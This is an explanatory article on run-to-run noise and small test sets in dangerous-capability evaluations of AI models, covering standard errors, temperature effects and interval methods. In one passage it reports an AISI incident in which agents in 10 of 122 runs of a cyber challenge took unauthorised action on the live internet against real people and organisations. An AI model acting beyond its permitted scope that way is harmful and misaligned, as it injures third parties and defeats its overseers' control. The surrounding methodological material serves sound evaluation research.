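# Run-to-run noise and small test sets in dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models

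## What dangerous-capability tests measure and why their scores vary

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm. These evaluations usually test whether the model could help somebody make or spread a pathogen, or whether it could hack into a well-defended network. In most of them, the model works through a set of items, each a question or task, and a grader marks each answer right or wrong. The pass rate is the share of items marked right.

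A biology item is typically a multiple-choice question about laboratory work, such as why an experiment failed. A hacking item is usually a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model must find and submit a secret string hidden in a deliberately vulnerable program or machine. Nobody can responsibly test a model by having it carry out a real attack, so each item is a proxy for some skill that an attacker would need.

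Developers test their own models before release and let some outsiders test them too. According to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, an organisation that writes biology tests, SecureBio got access to OpenAI's newest model on October 26, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. Governments also run tests. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes how the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, tested three OpenAI models on a simulated company network.

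### What hangs on the score

Developers publish many of the results in a system card, a report released with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for instance, describes "a set of pre-deployment evaluations", starting with those under the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

A capability threshold links a test score to a decision. It is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or limit release. OpenAI has two thresholds in each area it tracks, High and the more serious Critical. In a typical case, described in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated three models as High in both cybersecurity and biology and fitted safeguards to match. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding previously unknown vulnerabilities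 on its own and developing exploits against hardened real-world systems. GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity in September 2026.

That definition includes no pass rate, so people at the company have to decide whether a set of scores amounts to the ability in question. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts its evaluations by the threshold they inform. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the determination that both models met Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra met High for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards closely, saw only small movements in the biology scores since the previous generation. He doubted that the models deserved Critical in biology, but added that he was "not so confident that they don't." A few points on a small test could matter to a decision that close.

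Some of these decisions are hard to undo. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assesses Code World Model (CWM), a coding model whose weights Meta wanted to publish for anyone to download and run. Nobody can recall weights once they are published. Meta argued that releasing CWM would add little risk because it scored at or below the level of three open models already in circulation. That argument depends entirely on differences between scores, including scores on tests with as few as ten items.

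Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes the same kind of case for another open model, Beam, which the company rated "Limited" in all four of its risk categories. It based this partly on a trial with 20 people who had no scientific training. Ten used Beam and ten used a rival model, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, and an expert scored the plans. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, which Reflection took as evidence of "a slight observed relative safety advantage" for Beam. But 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and a single Kimi user scored 56. If that person had swapped groups with a Beam user who scored zero, and both had written the same plans, Beam would have looked worse, averaging 6.0 points to Kimi's 1.0. Reflection did say the result was not statistically significant.

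### How small the tests are

Twenty people is a small sample, and the automated tests are not much larger. The table gives the number of items in some of these tests that developers reported in 2026.

| Test | What one item is | Items | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | A challenge from a professional-level hacking competition | 40 | Meta |
| Native code exploitation | A template for a program that the model must exploit | 12 | Meta |
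| Hack The Box | A virtual machine to break into | 10 | Meta |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | A question on laboratory work with high-risk pathogens | 100 | Meta |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text-only part | A question on virology methods and troubleshooting | 107 of 279 | Reflection |
| ABC-Bench Fragment Design | A DNA sequence to divide into pieces for later assembly | 10 | Reflection |
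| Bio-Probe | An unpublished experimental result to predict | 21 | OpenAI |

Some tests are larger, such as the public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biological knowledge that Meta also used. But the tests in Meta's report generally get smaller as they get closer to what people worry about, from over a thousand questions on background knowledge to a hundred on handling pathogens and ten machines to break into. Tests with the same name can also differ. Meta used an older, text-only version of the Virology Capabilities Test with 101 questions, so its scores and Reflection's come from different sets of questions.

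Test sets are small partly because writing the questions takes expert time. Specialists with doctorates write and review SecureBio's questions, and writing good questions requires laboratory experience. Bio-Probe is an extreme case. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company collected 21 private results from seven academics, who had run the experiments in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet shared them publicly. The model reads the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. OpenAI calls the test exploratory. Making it ten times larger at the same rate would require about seventy academics willing to share unpublished work, and each item loses its value once the result is published.

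The second reason is secrecy. Testers cannot simply pool their best questions. If the answers are on the internet, a model may have learned them in training, a problem known as contamination, and publishing a good question can also help an attacker. Turner notes that OpenAI had two pandemic experts probe GPT-6.2 Astra for sensitive information about biological threats and released only their overall verdict, on the grounds that the specific findings could be dangerous.

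Long tasks also take a lot of running time. Meta gave each model ten attempts at every Cybench challenge, with up to 15 minutes per attempt, which comes to as much as 100 hours per model for 40 items. Reflection allowed two and a half hours for each attempt at a DNA design task. The longest of these tasks is AISI's Zero Energy, a simulated network with no deliberately planted way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the last one, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol completed none. The gap between Sol and the two Astra models is clear without statistics, but most gaps are narrower.

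### Meta's Cybench counts

Meta's results on Cybench are an example of the narrower kind. Each model used a simple agent that let it run commands and Python code, and it got no hints about the intermediate steps. Meta counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of its ten attempts, a measure called pass@10.

| Model | Challenges solved, of 40 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7 | 17.5% |
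| Qwen3-Coder | 10 | 25.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11 | 27.5% |
| CWM | 10 | 25.0% |

These models are weak by the standards of late 2026, but they are a useful example because Meta published the full counts, so anyone can calculate the uncertainty. Meta gave confidence intervals for its biology scores but not for these counts.

Meta put the low counts down to the limitations of frontier models, and that no longer holds. *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, puts that model and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 at 100%. Their score is for a single attempt per challenge, a much stricter measure than one success in ten. (Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 challenges because of infrastructure constraints, so even a 40-item test can shrink.)

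Cybench therefore can't distinguish between the strongest models, and developers have moved on to harder tests. The tests Anthropic reports for Claude Mythos 5.1 include ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. ExploitBench is already becoming less useful for comparing top models. OpenAI reported a perfect score for Astra, worried about contamination, and built a new internal version from 20 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026. Progress in the models therefore doesn't solve the problem of small tests and may make it worse, since each replacement has to be new, hard and private.

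### Standard error and confidence interval

CWM solved 10 of 40 challenges, or 25%. How different might that score have been if Meta had used another 40 similar challenges?

The standard error is the usual answer. It is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates, due to chance. For a pass rate $p$ on $n$ items, the simplest version is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{40}} \approx 0.068,$$

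or about 7 percentage points. In whole challenges that is a little under three. Suppose a model's true rate is exactly 25%. On a random set of 40 challenges it would solve between 8 and 12 about 64% of the time, and 7 or fewer about 18% of the time, with no change in its ability at all. Seven is what Llama 4 Maverick got.

The calculation treats the 40 challenges as independent draws from a large pool of similar ones, which is a simplification because they all come from four competitions.

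A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range, using a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. The range extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, which gives 12% to 38% for CWM, though this rule needs some correction with so few items. The 95% describes how often the method works over many uses. People often read it as a 95% chance that the true value lies in this particular range, which is not quite the same.

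Adding items narrows the range slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of $n$. Halving it takes four times as many items, so Meta would have needed 160 challenges instead of 40. Meta's biology results for CWM show the effect of test size. CWM scored 78.1% plus or minus 2.3 points on the 1,273-question knowledge test and 31.2% plus or minus 7.8 points on the 100-question pathogen test, even though Meta ran the pathogen test seven times. Human experts scored 31.0% on the pathogen test, and the interval is wide enough that CWM could be well above or well below them.

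### Where the variation comes from

A different set of items is only one of the things that could have changed CWM's score. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a survey post on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR, criticizes testers for often treating a language model as if it gave one fixed output for each input. Chance enters through the way a model picks its words, the hardware, the environment in which an agent works, and the evaluation procedure itself. For dangerous-capability tests, it is convenient to sort these sources into four groups. One involves the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions.

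| Source | What could have gone differently | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | The same model passes an item on one try and fails it on the next | Beam solved all ten of Reflection's DNA design tasks at least once, but passed only 23 of 28 scored attempts |
| Choice of items | The testers could have used other questions | Reflection left out the 172 virology questions that need images |
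| Prompts and scaffold | The testers could have worded the instructions differently or supplied other tools | Meta tried six system prompts on CWM, and its pathogen-test score ranged from 28.9% to 34.0% |
| Grader | Another grader could have marked the same answer differently | Reflection had three AI models vote on whether free-text biology answers were correct |

Some of this variation is random error and some is systematic. Random error raises the score on some repetitions and lowers it on others, so it tends to average out as testers add attempts or items. Systematic error shifts the score in the same direction every time, so repeating the test does not reduce it.

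Meta's Cybench results probably contain both kinds. Its agent had only basic tools, and Meta warns that this may understate what the models could do with better ones. Meta also noticed gpt-oss-120b giving general advice on how to solve a challenge without carrying out the steps, which it called a "soft refusal". As a hypothetical example, if this habit made the model fail three challenges it was able to solve, its score would be 7.5 points too low, a bit more than one standard error. If Meta had used four hundred challenges of the same kind and the model had failed the same share of them because of this habit, the confidence interval would be much narrower, but the score would still be 7.5 points too low.

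Weak tools and refusals make a model look safer than it is. Contamination can make it look more dangerous than it is, because a model that has seen the answers gets credit for ability it may not have. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

A source of variation in the table can count as random or systematic error, depending on what the testers varied. If a team uses one prompt throughout, that choice shifts its scores up or down by a constant amount, which its own repeated runs can't reveal. When ten teams each choose their own prompt, their scores will scatter around an average, and the scatter will look like random error to someone comparing their system cards.

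## Why the same model scores differently when the test is repeated

A model can get a different score when a tester repeats a test with the same items, prompt, tools and grader. This is due to within-item variation, meaning that the model succeeds on some items in one attempt and fails on them in another.

Suppose a model has a true success rate of $p_i$ on item $i$. If the outcomes on different items are independent, the scores from single runs of an $N$-item test have a standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from the average) of

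$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

An item that the model always passes or always fails adds nothing to this sum, while an item it passes half the time adds the most. So a test is noisiest when it has many items that the model passes only some of the time.

### Temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token it could write next. Software then converts these scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them. Temperature, $T$, controls how far the high-scoring tokens dominate:

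$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become 69% and 31%, and at 0.2 they become 88% and 12%. The formula is undefined at zero, so by convention temperature 0 means always taking the token with the highest score.

That ought to make the output the same every time, but the scores can shift slightly between runs. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the total depends on the order of the additions. A computer that kept only three significant digits and added 1000 + 4 + 4 from left to right would get 1000, because it would round 1004 down to 1000 twice. If it added the two fours first, it would get 1010.

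Hardware rounds the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can vary because the hardware splits each calculation across many processing units and often handles several users' requests in one batch. The differences are tiny and usually change nothing, but if two tokens are almost tied, they can decide which one the model writes. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) lists rounding, parallel processing, hardware-specific optimisations and batching among the causes, and reports that scores varied at temperature 0 both on the researchers' own machines and through a commercial provider.

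### How small differences grow

Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so one changed word can alter everything after it. This matters most for agents, which are models that use tools to work through long tasks. The agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested averaged about 31 tool calls per attempt. For one of their models, DeepSWE-preview, two runs of the same task typically first differed at the fifth token at temperature 1 and at the 56th at temperature 0, which is still very near the start.

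In one example, the model Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django, a web framework. Two runs at temperature 0 matched for the first 93 tokens. Then, while the model was still reasoning about what to do, one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

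The environment can also vary. In *WatchPoint*, Yang, Yang and Liu (2026) ran coding agents on web-development projects and searched the logs for reasons repeated runs differed. Sometimes a web server took longer to start, so the agent got an error message and tried to fix a problem that didn't exist in the other run. Commands sometimes hit a 60-second time limit in only one run, and the system could list the same files in a different order. Yang and colleagues attribute the variation to this kind of tool use and not to the model's sampling. But tool use can't explain all of the variation, since the two Django runs diverged before the model had used any tool.

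### Ten runs of the same agent

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much all this moves a score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that an agent must fix, with automated tests to check each fix. They combined three models with two scaffolds to make six agents. They ran each agent ten times at the temperature its developers recommend and ten times at temperature 0, for 60,000 attempts in total. The table gives the average score and standard deviation for each set of ten runs.

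| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

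In each set of ten runs, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points for three of the six agents and between 1.0 and 1.5 for the other three, although the paper's summary says that standard deviations exceed 1.5 points even at temperature 0.

Temperature 0 didn't reduce the noise for any of the agents. For four of them the standard deviation was higher, but a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so the increases may not be real. The effect on DeepSWE-preview's average score is much clearer, a drop of more than a third. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a tester who chose temperature 0 to make the results repeatable would have made that model look safer than it is, without reducing the noise.

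With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs of the same agent will differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points from single runs may be only noise. They recommend running each agent several times, using a power calculation to choose the number of runs. They also recommend reporting how often the agent succeeds at least once in several attempts and how often it succeeds every time. On R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 15.5% of tasks all five times. Five attempts would therefore give a mixture of passes and failures on 37.4% of tasks.

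These figures come from a test with 500 items, and most dangerous-capability tests are far smaller. If a 40-item test had the same mix of easy, hard and uncertain items, a standard deviation of 1.5 points would become 5.3 points, or about two items. On a ten-item test it would be 10.6 points.

### Other coding and science tests

Yang and colleagues tested WatchPoint, a system that inspects a web application after a coding agent has failed a task and gives the agent feedback for a second try. They ran the same agent with and without WatchPoint, both times at temperature 0. Because the feedback arrives only after a failed first attempt, they reasoned that any difference in first-attempt results must be noise. Between the two runs, the first-attempt result flipped between pass and fail on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%). With a second model, it flipped on 104 of 820.

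Those counts probably overstate the noise somewhat. The tasks in each project build on one another, and a run skips the rest of the project once the agent has failed the same task twice. So when feedback helps the agent pass an early task, the agent also gets to attempt later ones. In one project, this gave it eight more tasks to attempt. The projects where WatchPoint was off in both runs allow a cleaner comparison. Even there, the agent completed half the tasks in one project in the first run and none in the second. In another, it went from 30% to none.

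Most flips cancel out in the overall score. The first-attempt pass rate was 18.0% in one run and 16.4% in the other, even though more than a tenth of the individual results changed. A stable overall score is therefore weak evidence that a model can reliably solve any particular item.

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes to find a published scientific model, such as one that estimates the redshift of galaxies from images, and write the code to run it. They varied the size of the language model, the time limit, the information in the prompt and two other settings, which produced 432 configurations for each of four tasks. They ran each configuration five times.

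In 42% of the configurations, the agent finished in some runs and ran out of time in others. A fixed time limit can turn a small delay into a complete failure. On three of the tasks, counting only runs that finished and made a genuine attempt, differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variance in scores. The other 53.9% came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration.

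The 53.9% depends on how different the configurations were. On the fourth task, an astronomy quiz, nearly all the agents relied on the same weak scientific model and the configurations scored almost the same, so repetition accounted for about 93% of the variance. If two successive versions of a model are also close in ability, repeat noise could make up most of the difference between their scores. By contrast, when the prompt included a full recipe for the galaxy task, every completed run got the same score.

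Developers run into the same problem when they compare their own results with published ones. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports scores on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by agents, for two earlier models:

| Model | Public leaderboard | Anthropic's own setup | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.0% | 29.0% | 1.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.4% | 24.7% | 3.3 |

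Anthropic gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model and describes both differences as within noise. That is plausible, but the standard error may be too large for comparing two measurements on the same tasks. It usually includes uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and that choice is the same for both measurements. The leaderboard also used three attempts per task with the Claude Code scaffold, so some of the difference may come from the setup. Opus 5 leads Fable 5 by 8.6 points on the leaderboard but by 4.3 points in Anthropic's own results.

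### Repeated attempts at hacking tasks

Most of the evidence so far comes from ordinary coding and science tasks, and much of it from models that are weak by the standards of late 2026. The mechanisms should also apply to dangerous-capability tests, but the exact figures may differ. The best public evidence on hazardous tasks comes from AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into and take over.

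AISI built one range, The Last Ones, as a 32-step attack on a company network. It estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. The table shows how often each model completed the whole attack.

| Range | Model | Full solves |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
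| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | GPT-5.5 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step test. If its true success rate was 30%, a single attempt would have had a 70% chance of failing, and AISI would then have had no full solve to report. The model completed 22 steps on average, so a tester who recorded only "solved" or "not solved" from one run would probably have missed how close it was.

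Ten attempts give a much better estimate than one, but chance can still change the result substantially. If the true rate is 30%, the standard error of a ten-attempt pass rate is 14.5 percentage points. AISI later reported six solves out of ten for the newer version of Mythos Preview, twice as many as for the earlier version. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, gives about a 37% chance of a gap at least that large between two versions with the same true rate. The newer version's three solves of Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, are better evidence of progress.

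A difference of a few percentage points can change how models rank on AISI's shorter hacking tasks. In April 2026 AISI reported a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* later reported 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview ranks above GPT-5.5 if the earlier figure is used and below it if the later one is. The two Mythos Preview figures may cover different sets of tasks, so the difference between them isn't necessarily run-to-run noise.

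Results on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, had no such ambiguity. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that, with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, both Astra models solved it in every completed run and Sol never did. Repeated runs agree when a task is far below or far above a model's ability. They disagree most when the model is just becoming able to do the task, which is often when a developer most needs to know whether it has reached a capability threshold.

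Repeats can also reveal behaviour that is too rare to show up reliably in a few attempts. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a single cyber challenge that the institute ran 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. If every run had the same chance of this, a set of ten runs would include no such action more than 40% of the time.

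### What repeats can fix

Averaging over $n$ runs divides the standard error from within-item variation by $\sqrt{n}$, so ten runs would cut it from 5.3 points to about 1.7.

With more runs, the average gets closer to the model's benchmark accuracy, which is its true average success on the items in the test. It does not necessarily get closer to the model's generalized accuracy, which is its true average success on the wider population of items that the test represents. A tester who runs the same 40 challenges a thousand times will know very precisely how the model does on those 40, but not how it would do on others. Meta's pathogen test is a mild example, since its confidence interval was still wide after seven runs.

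Repeating a test also does not reduce systematic error, such as the effect of refusals, contamination or a single fixed prompt. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of research on agent reliability, therefore recommends repeating identical tasks and, separately, varying the users' inputs. It also recommends retesting at intervals. Princeton CITP's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a submission to the American standards agency, describes the evidence base as 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs.

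### How many repeats to run

The right number depends on how noisy the runs are and how small a difference matters. Bjarnason and colleagues use a standard formula for comparing two agents. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of single-run scores and $\Delta$ the true difference that the tester wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, each agent needs about

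$$n = 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs. With $\sigma$ at 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs per agent and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. On the hypothetical 40-item test, where $\sigma$ is 5.3 points, it would take 5 runs per agent to detect a 10-point difference and 18 to detect a 5-point one. These numbers apply only to differences on the items in the test.

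To use the formula, a tester needs an estimate of $\sigma$, and two runs are enough for a rough one. An item with success rate $p_i$ flips between two runs with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$. So if $F$ of the $N$ items flip, the standard deviation of a single run's score is approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{F/2}}{N}.$$

If two runs of a 40-item test disagree on 8 items, the estimated run-to-run standard deviation is $\sqrt{8/2}/40$, or 5 percentage points. This is often better than computing a standard deviation from three or four total scores, because it uses the result on every item.

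The shortcut assumes that the items are independent, which can be badly wrong when tasks build on one another. It gives a standard deviation of about 0.8 points for the 113 flips that Yang and colleagues counted. Yet they warn that noise alone can move their overall two-attempt score by 6 points, because one early failure can make the rest of a project fail. For tests like theirs, it is safer to treat each project as one item and measure how much the project scores vary.

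Wiedmann and colleagues suggest about five runs per configuration to reach a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variance in the averaged scores reflects real differences between configurations. Five runs met that target on average for genuine attempts, but the score of any single configuration was still uncertain. On the galaxy task, the 95% confidence interval after five runs extended in each direction by an average of 92% of the distance between a trivial score and the scientific model's own score. Five runs can therefore be enough to rank a varied set of configurations but far too few to compare one of them with a fixed threshold.

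A single long task such as a cyber range needs the most repeats, because there are no other items to average over. At a true success rate of 30%, reducing the standard error to 5 percentage points would take 84 attempts. The tester may be able to stop much sooner if the first few attempts all succeed or all fail and the decision doesn't depend on the exact rate.

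## Too few items: how to compute an honest interval

How wide an honest interval should be depends on what the tester wants to estimate.

### Benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues formally distinguish benchmark accuracy, which covers only the items in the test, from generalized accuracy, which covers all potential items like them. NIST, the American standards agency, published the report in February 2026 as AI 800-3.

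The average score is a reasonable estimate of either, but the interval for generalized accuracy has to be wider because it also accounts for the choice of items. According to NIST's summary of the report, evaluators often give a single score without saying clearly which they are estimating.

A safety claim usually needs generalized accuracy, because the fear is that a criminal will use the model to break into systems that aren't in any test.

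Some people would object that the wider population doesn't exist. Nobody drew the Cybench challenges at random from a pool, and it is unclear what would count as a similar challenge. On this view, testers should make claims only about the test they ran. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) do this for part of their benchmark, which tests agents on 15 mock phone apps. They treat the apps as a curated set, so their intervals don't account for the variation that would come from building different apps. A fixed test can also be what matters, for example if a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that completes a particular cyber range.

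The objection is a good reason to make a narrower claim, but developers usually claim more. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using AI models to rate language learners, gives a similar example. With three models as raters, one measure of reliability was 0.93 if the three stood for any capable model and 0.98 if the claim covered only those three. The tutorial calls the higher figure "legitimate only for the narrower claim". Likewise, a developer can use the narrower interval to say that a model solves about 25% of these 40 challenges, but needs the wider one to say that the model adds little cyber risk.

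Even the wider interval, for generalized accuracy, allows for bad luck in the choice of items but not for experts who consistently write questions that are easier or harder than the real work. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that treating tasks as random draws is a modelling assumption, and that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

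### The variance of a mean score

Suppose a test has $n$ items and the model makes $K$ attempts at each. The observed score on item $i$ is the model's true success rate on that item plus some luck:

$$\bar{s}_i = p_i + e_i.$$

The true rate $p_i$ differs from item to item, and its variance across the population of items is the between-item variance, $\tau^2$. The outcome of a single attempt at item $i$ has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, and averaging $K$ independent attempts divides this by $K$. The within-item variance, $\omega^2$, is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over the population.

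Luck averages out to zero on easy and hard items alike, so it is uncorrelated with $p_i$, and the two variances simply add up to $\tau^2 + \omega^2/K$. The test score is the average of $n$ independent item scores, which divides the total by $n$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\tau^2 + \omega^2/K}{n}.$$

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Adding items shrinks both terms, while adding attempts per item shrinks only the second. For benchmark accuracy the items are fixed, so the $\tau^2$ term drops out, leaving $\omega^2/(nK)$.

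For example, a 40-item test might have $\tau^2 = 0.15$ and $\omega^2 = 0.06$. On right-or-wrong items, the two always sum to $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the generalized accuracy, so these values fit a model that succeeds 30% of the time.

| Attempts per item | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 points | 7.2 points |
| 3 | 2.2 | 6.5 |
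| 10 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 6.1 |

Ten attempts per item make the benchmark accuracy three times as precise but barely improve the estimate of generalized accuracy. Running 54 items once each would have given the same 6.2 points with 54 attempts instead of 400.

Repeated attempts reduce the standard error more when the model's results on the same item vary more between attempts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which the items' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so that $\tau^2$ is 1/12 and $\omega^2$ is 1/6. Two attempts per item then cut the variance by a third, and four cut it by half. On 40 items, ten attempts per item would reduce the standard error from 7.9 points to 5.0. A small pilot with a few attempts per item can show how much results vary between attempts.

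To compute the standard error, a tester can average the attempts on each item, take the standard deviation of those $n$ averages and divide by $\sqrt{n}$. The result includes both kinds of variation, so the tester doesn't need to know $\tau^2$ or $\omega^2$.

The common mistake is to pool all $nK$ attempts as if each were a separate item. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each and got an average score of 48.25%. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but pooling the 400 attempts gave 2.5. The pooled standard error also shrinks toward zero as attempts increase, even if no tasks are added.

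Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. On a true-or-false test, for example, the model's chance of answering correctly might be spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. At temperature 0 it always gives its more likely answer, so it gets the same half of the questions right on every attempt. This removes the within-item variance but triples the between-item variance, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated attempts can no longer reduce the standard error because they all give the same answers.

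### Is the normal approximation good enough?

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent values approximately follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Miller recommends this method and considers the bootstrap, a popular alternative that resamples the data, unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated.

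Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the approximation makes intervals too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. They checked this on artificial data, where the true pass rate is known. They drew 100 true pass rates at random between 0 and 100%, and for each one they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). Then they computed intervals by several methods and measured each method's coverage, which is how often its intervals contained the true rate.

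Even with 100 items, the 95% normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Simple bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval did well at every sample size.

The simulation favors the Bayesian interval because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes. When they tried other distributions, Bayesian coverage still generally didn't fall below that of the normal interval. The Wilson interval assumes no distribution for the true rates, so its good performance is harder to dismiss.

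Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than their paper's title suggests. Miller's argument applies to evaluations with many questions, and most of his examples have thousands. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation at that size, and they avoid naming an exact cutoff. They argue that the better methods are as easy to use and no worse on large tests, so a tester has little reason to risk the normal approximation.

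Coverage also varies widely around the 92.5% average. On a 40-item test, if the true rate is 25%, the normal interval contains it 94.5% of the time, close to the intended 95%. If the true rate is 5%, the normal interval contains it only 87% of the time, while the Wilson interval still does so 95% of the time. Success rates on dangerous tasks start out low, so the normal interval is least reliable when a developer is looking for the first signs of a dangerous ability. If the model fails every item, the normal interval has zero width, so such results need separate treatment.

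### Four intervals for 10 successes in 40

CWM solved 10 of the 40 Cybench challenges. With $\hat{p}$ as the observed rate and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The normal interval uses one standard error, computed at the observed rate of 25%, in both directions. Wilson's method computes a separate standard error for each possible true rate. It includes a rate in the interval if that rate differs from the observed 25% by at most 1.96 times its own standard error.

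If the true rate is 40%, the standard error is 7.7 points and the observed 25% is about 1.9 standard errors away, so the interval includes 40%. If the true rate is 12%, the standard error falls to 5.1 points, which puts 25% about 2.5 standard errors away, so the interval excludes 12%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the success rate at which 10 or more successes would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the rate at which 10 or fewer would have that same chance.

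The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which true rates are plausible before the test. If the prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after $s$ successes in $n$ items the updated distribution, or posterior, is

$$\text{Beta}(1+s,\; 1+n-s),$$

which is Beta(11, 31) for CWM. The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Unlike an ordinary confidence interval, it does have a 95% probability of containing the true rate, given the prior.

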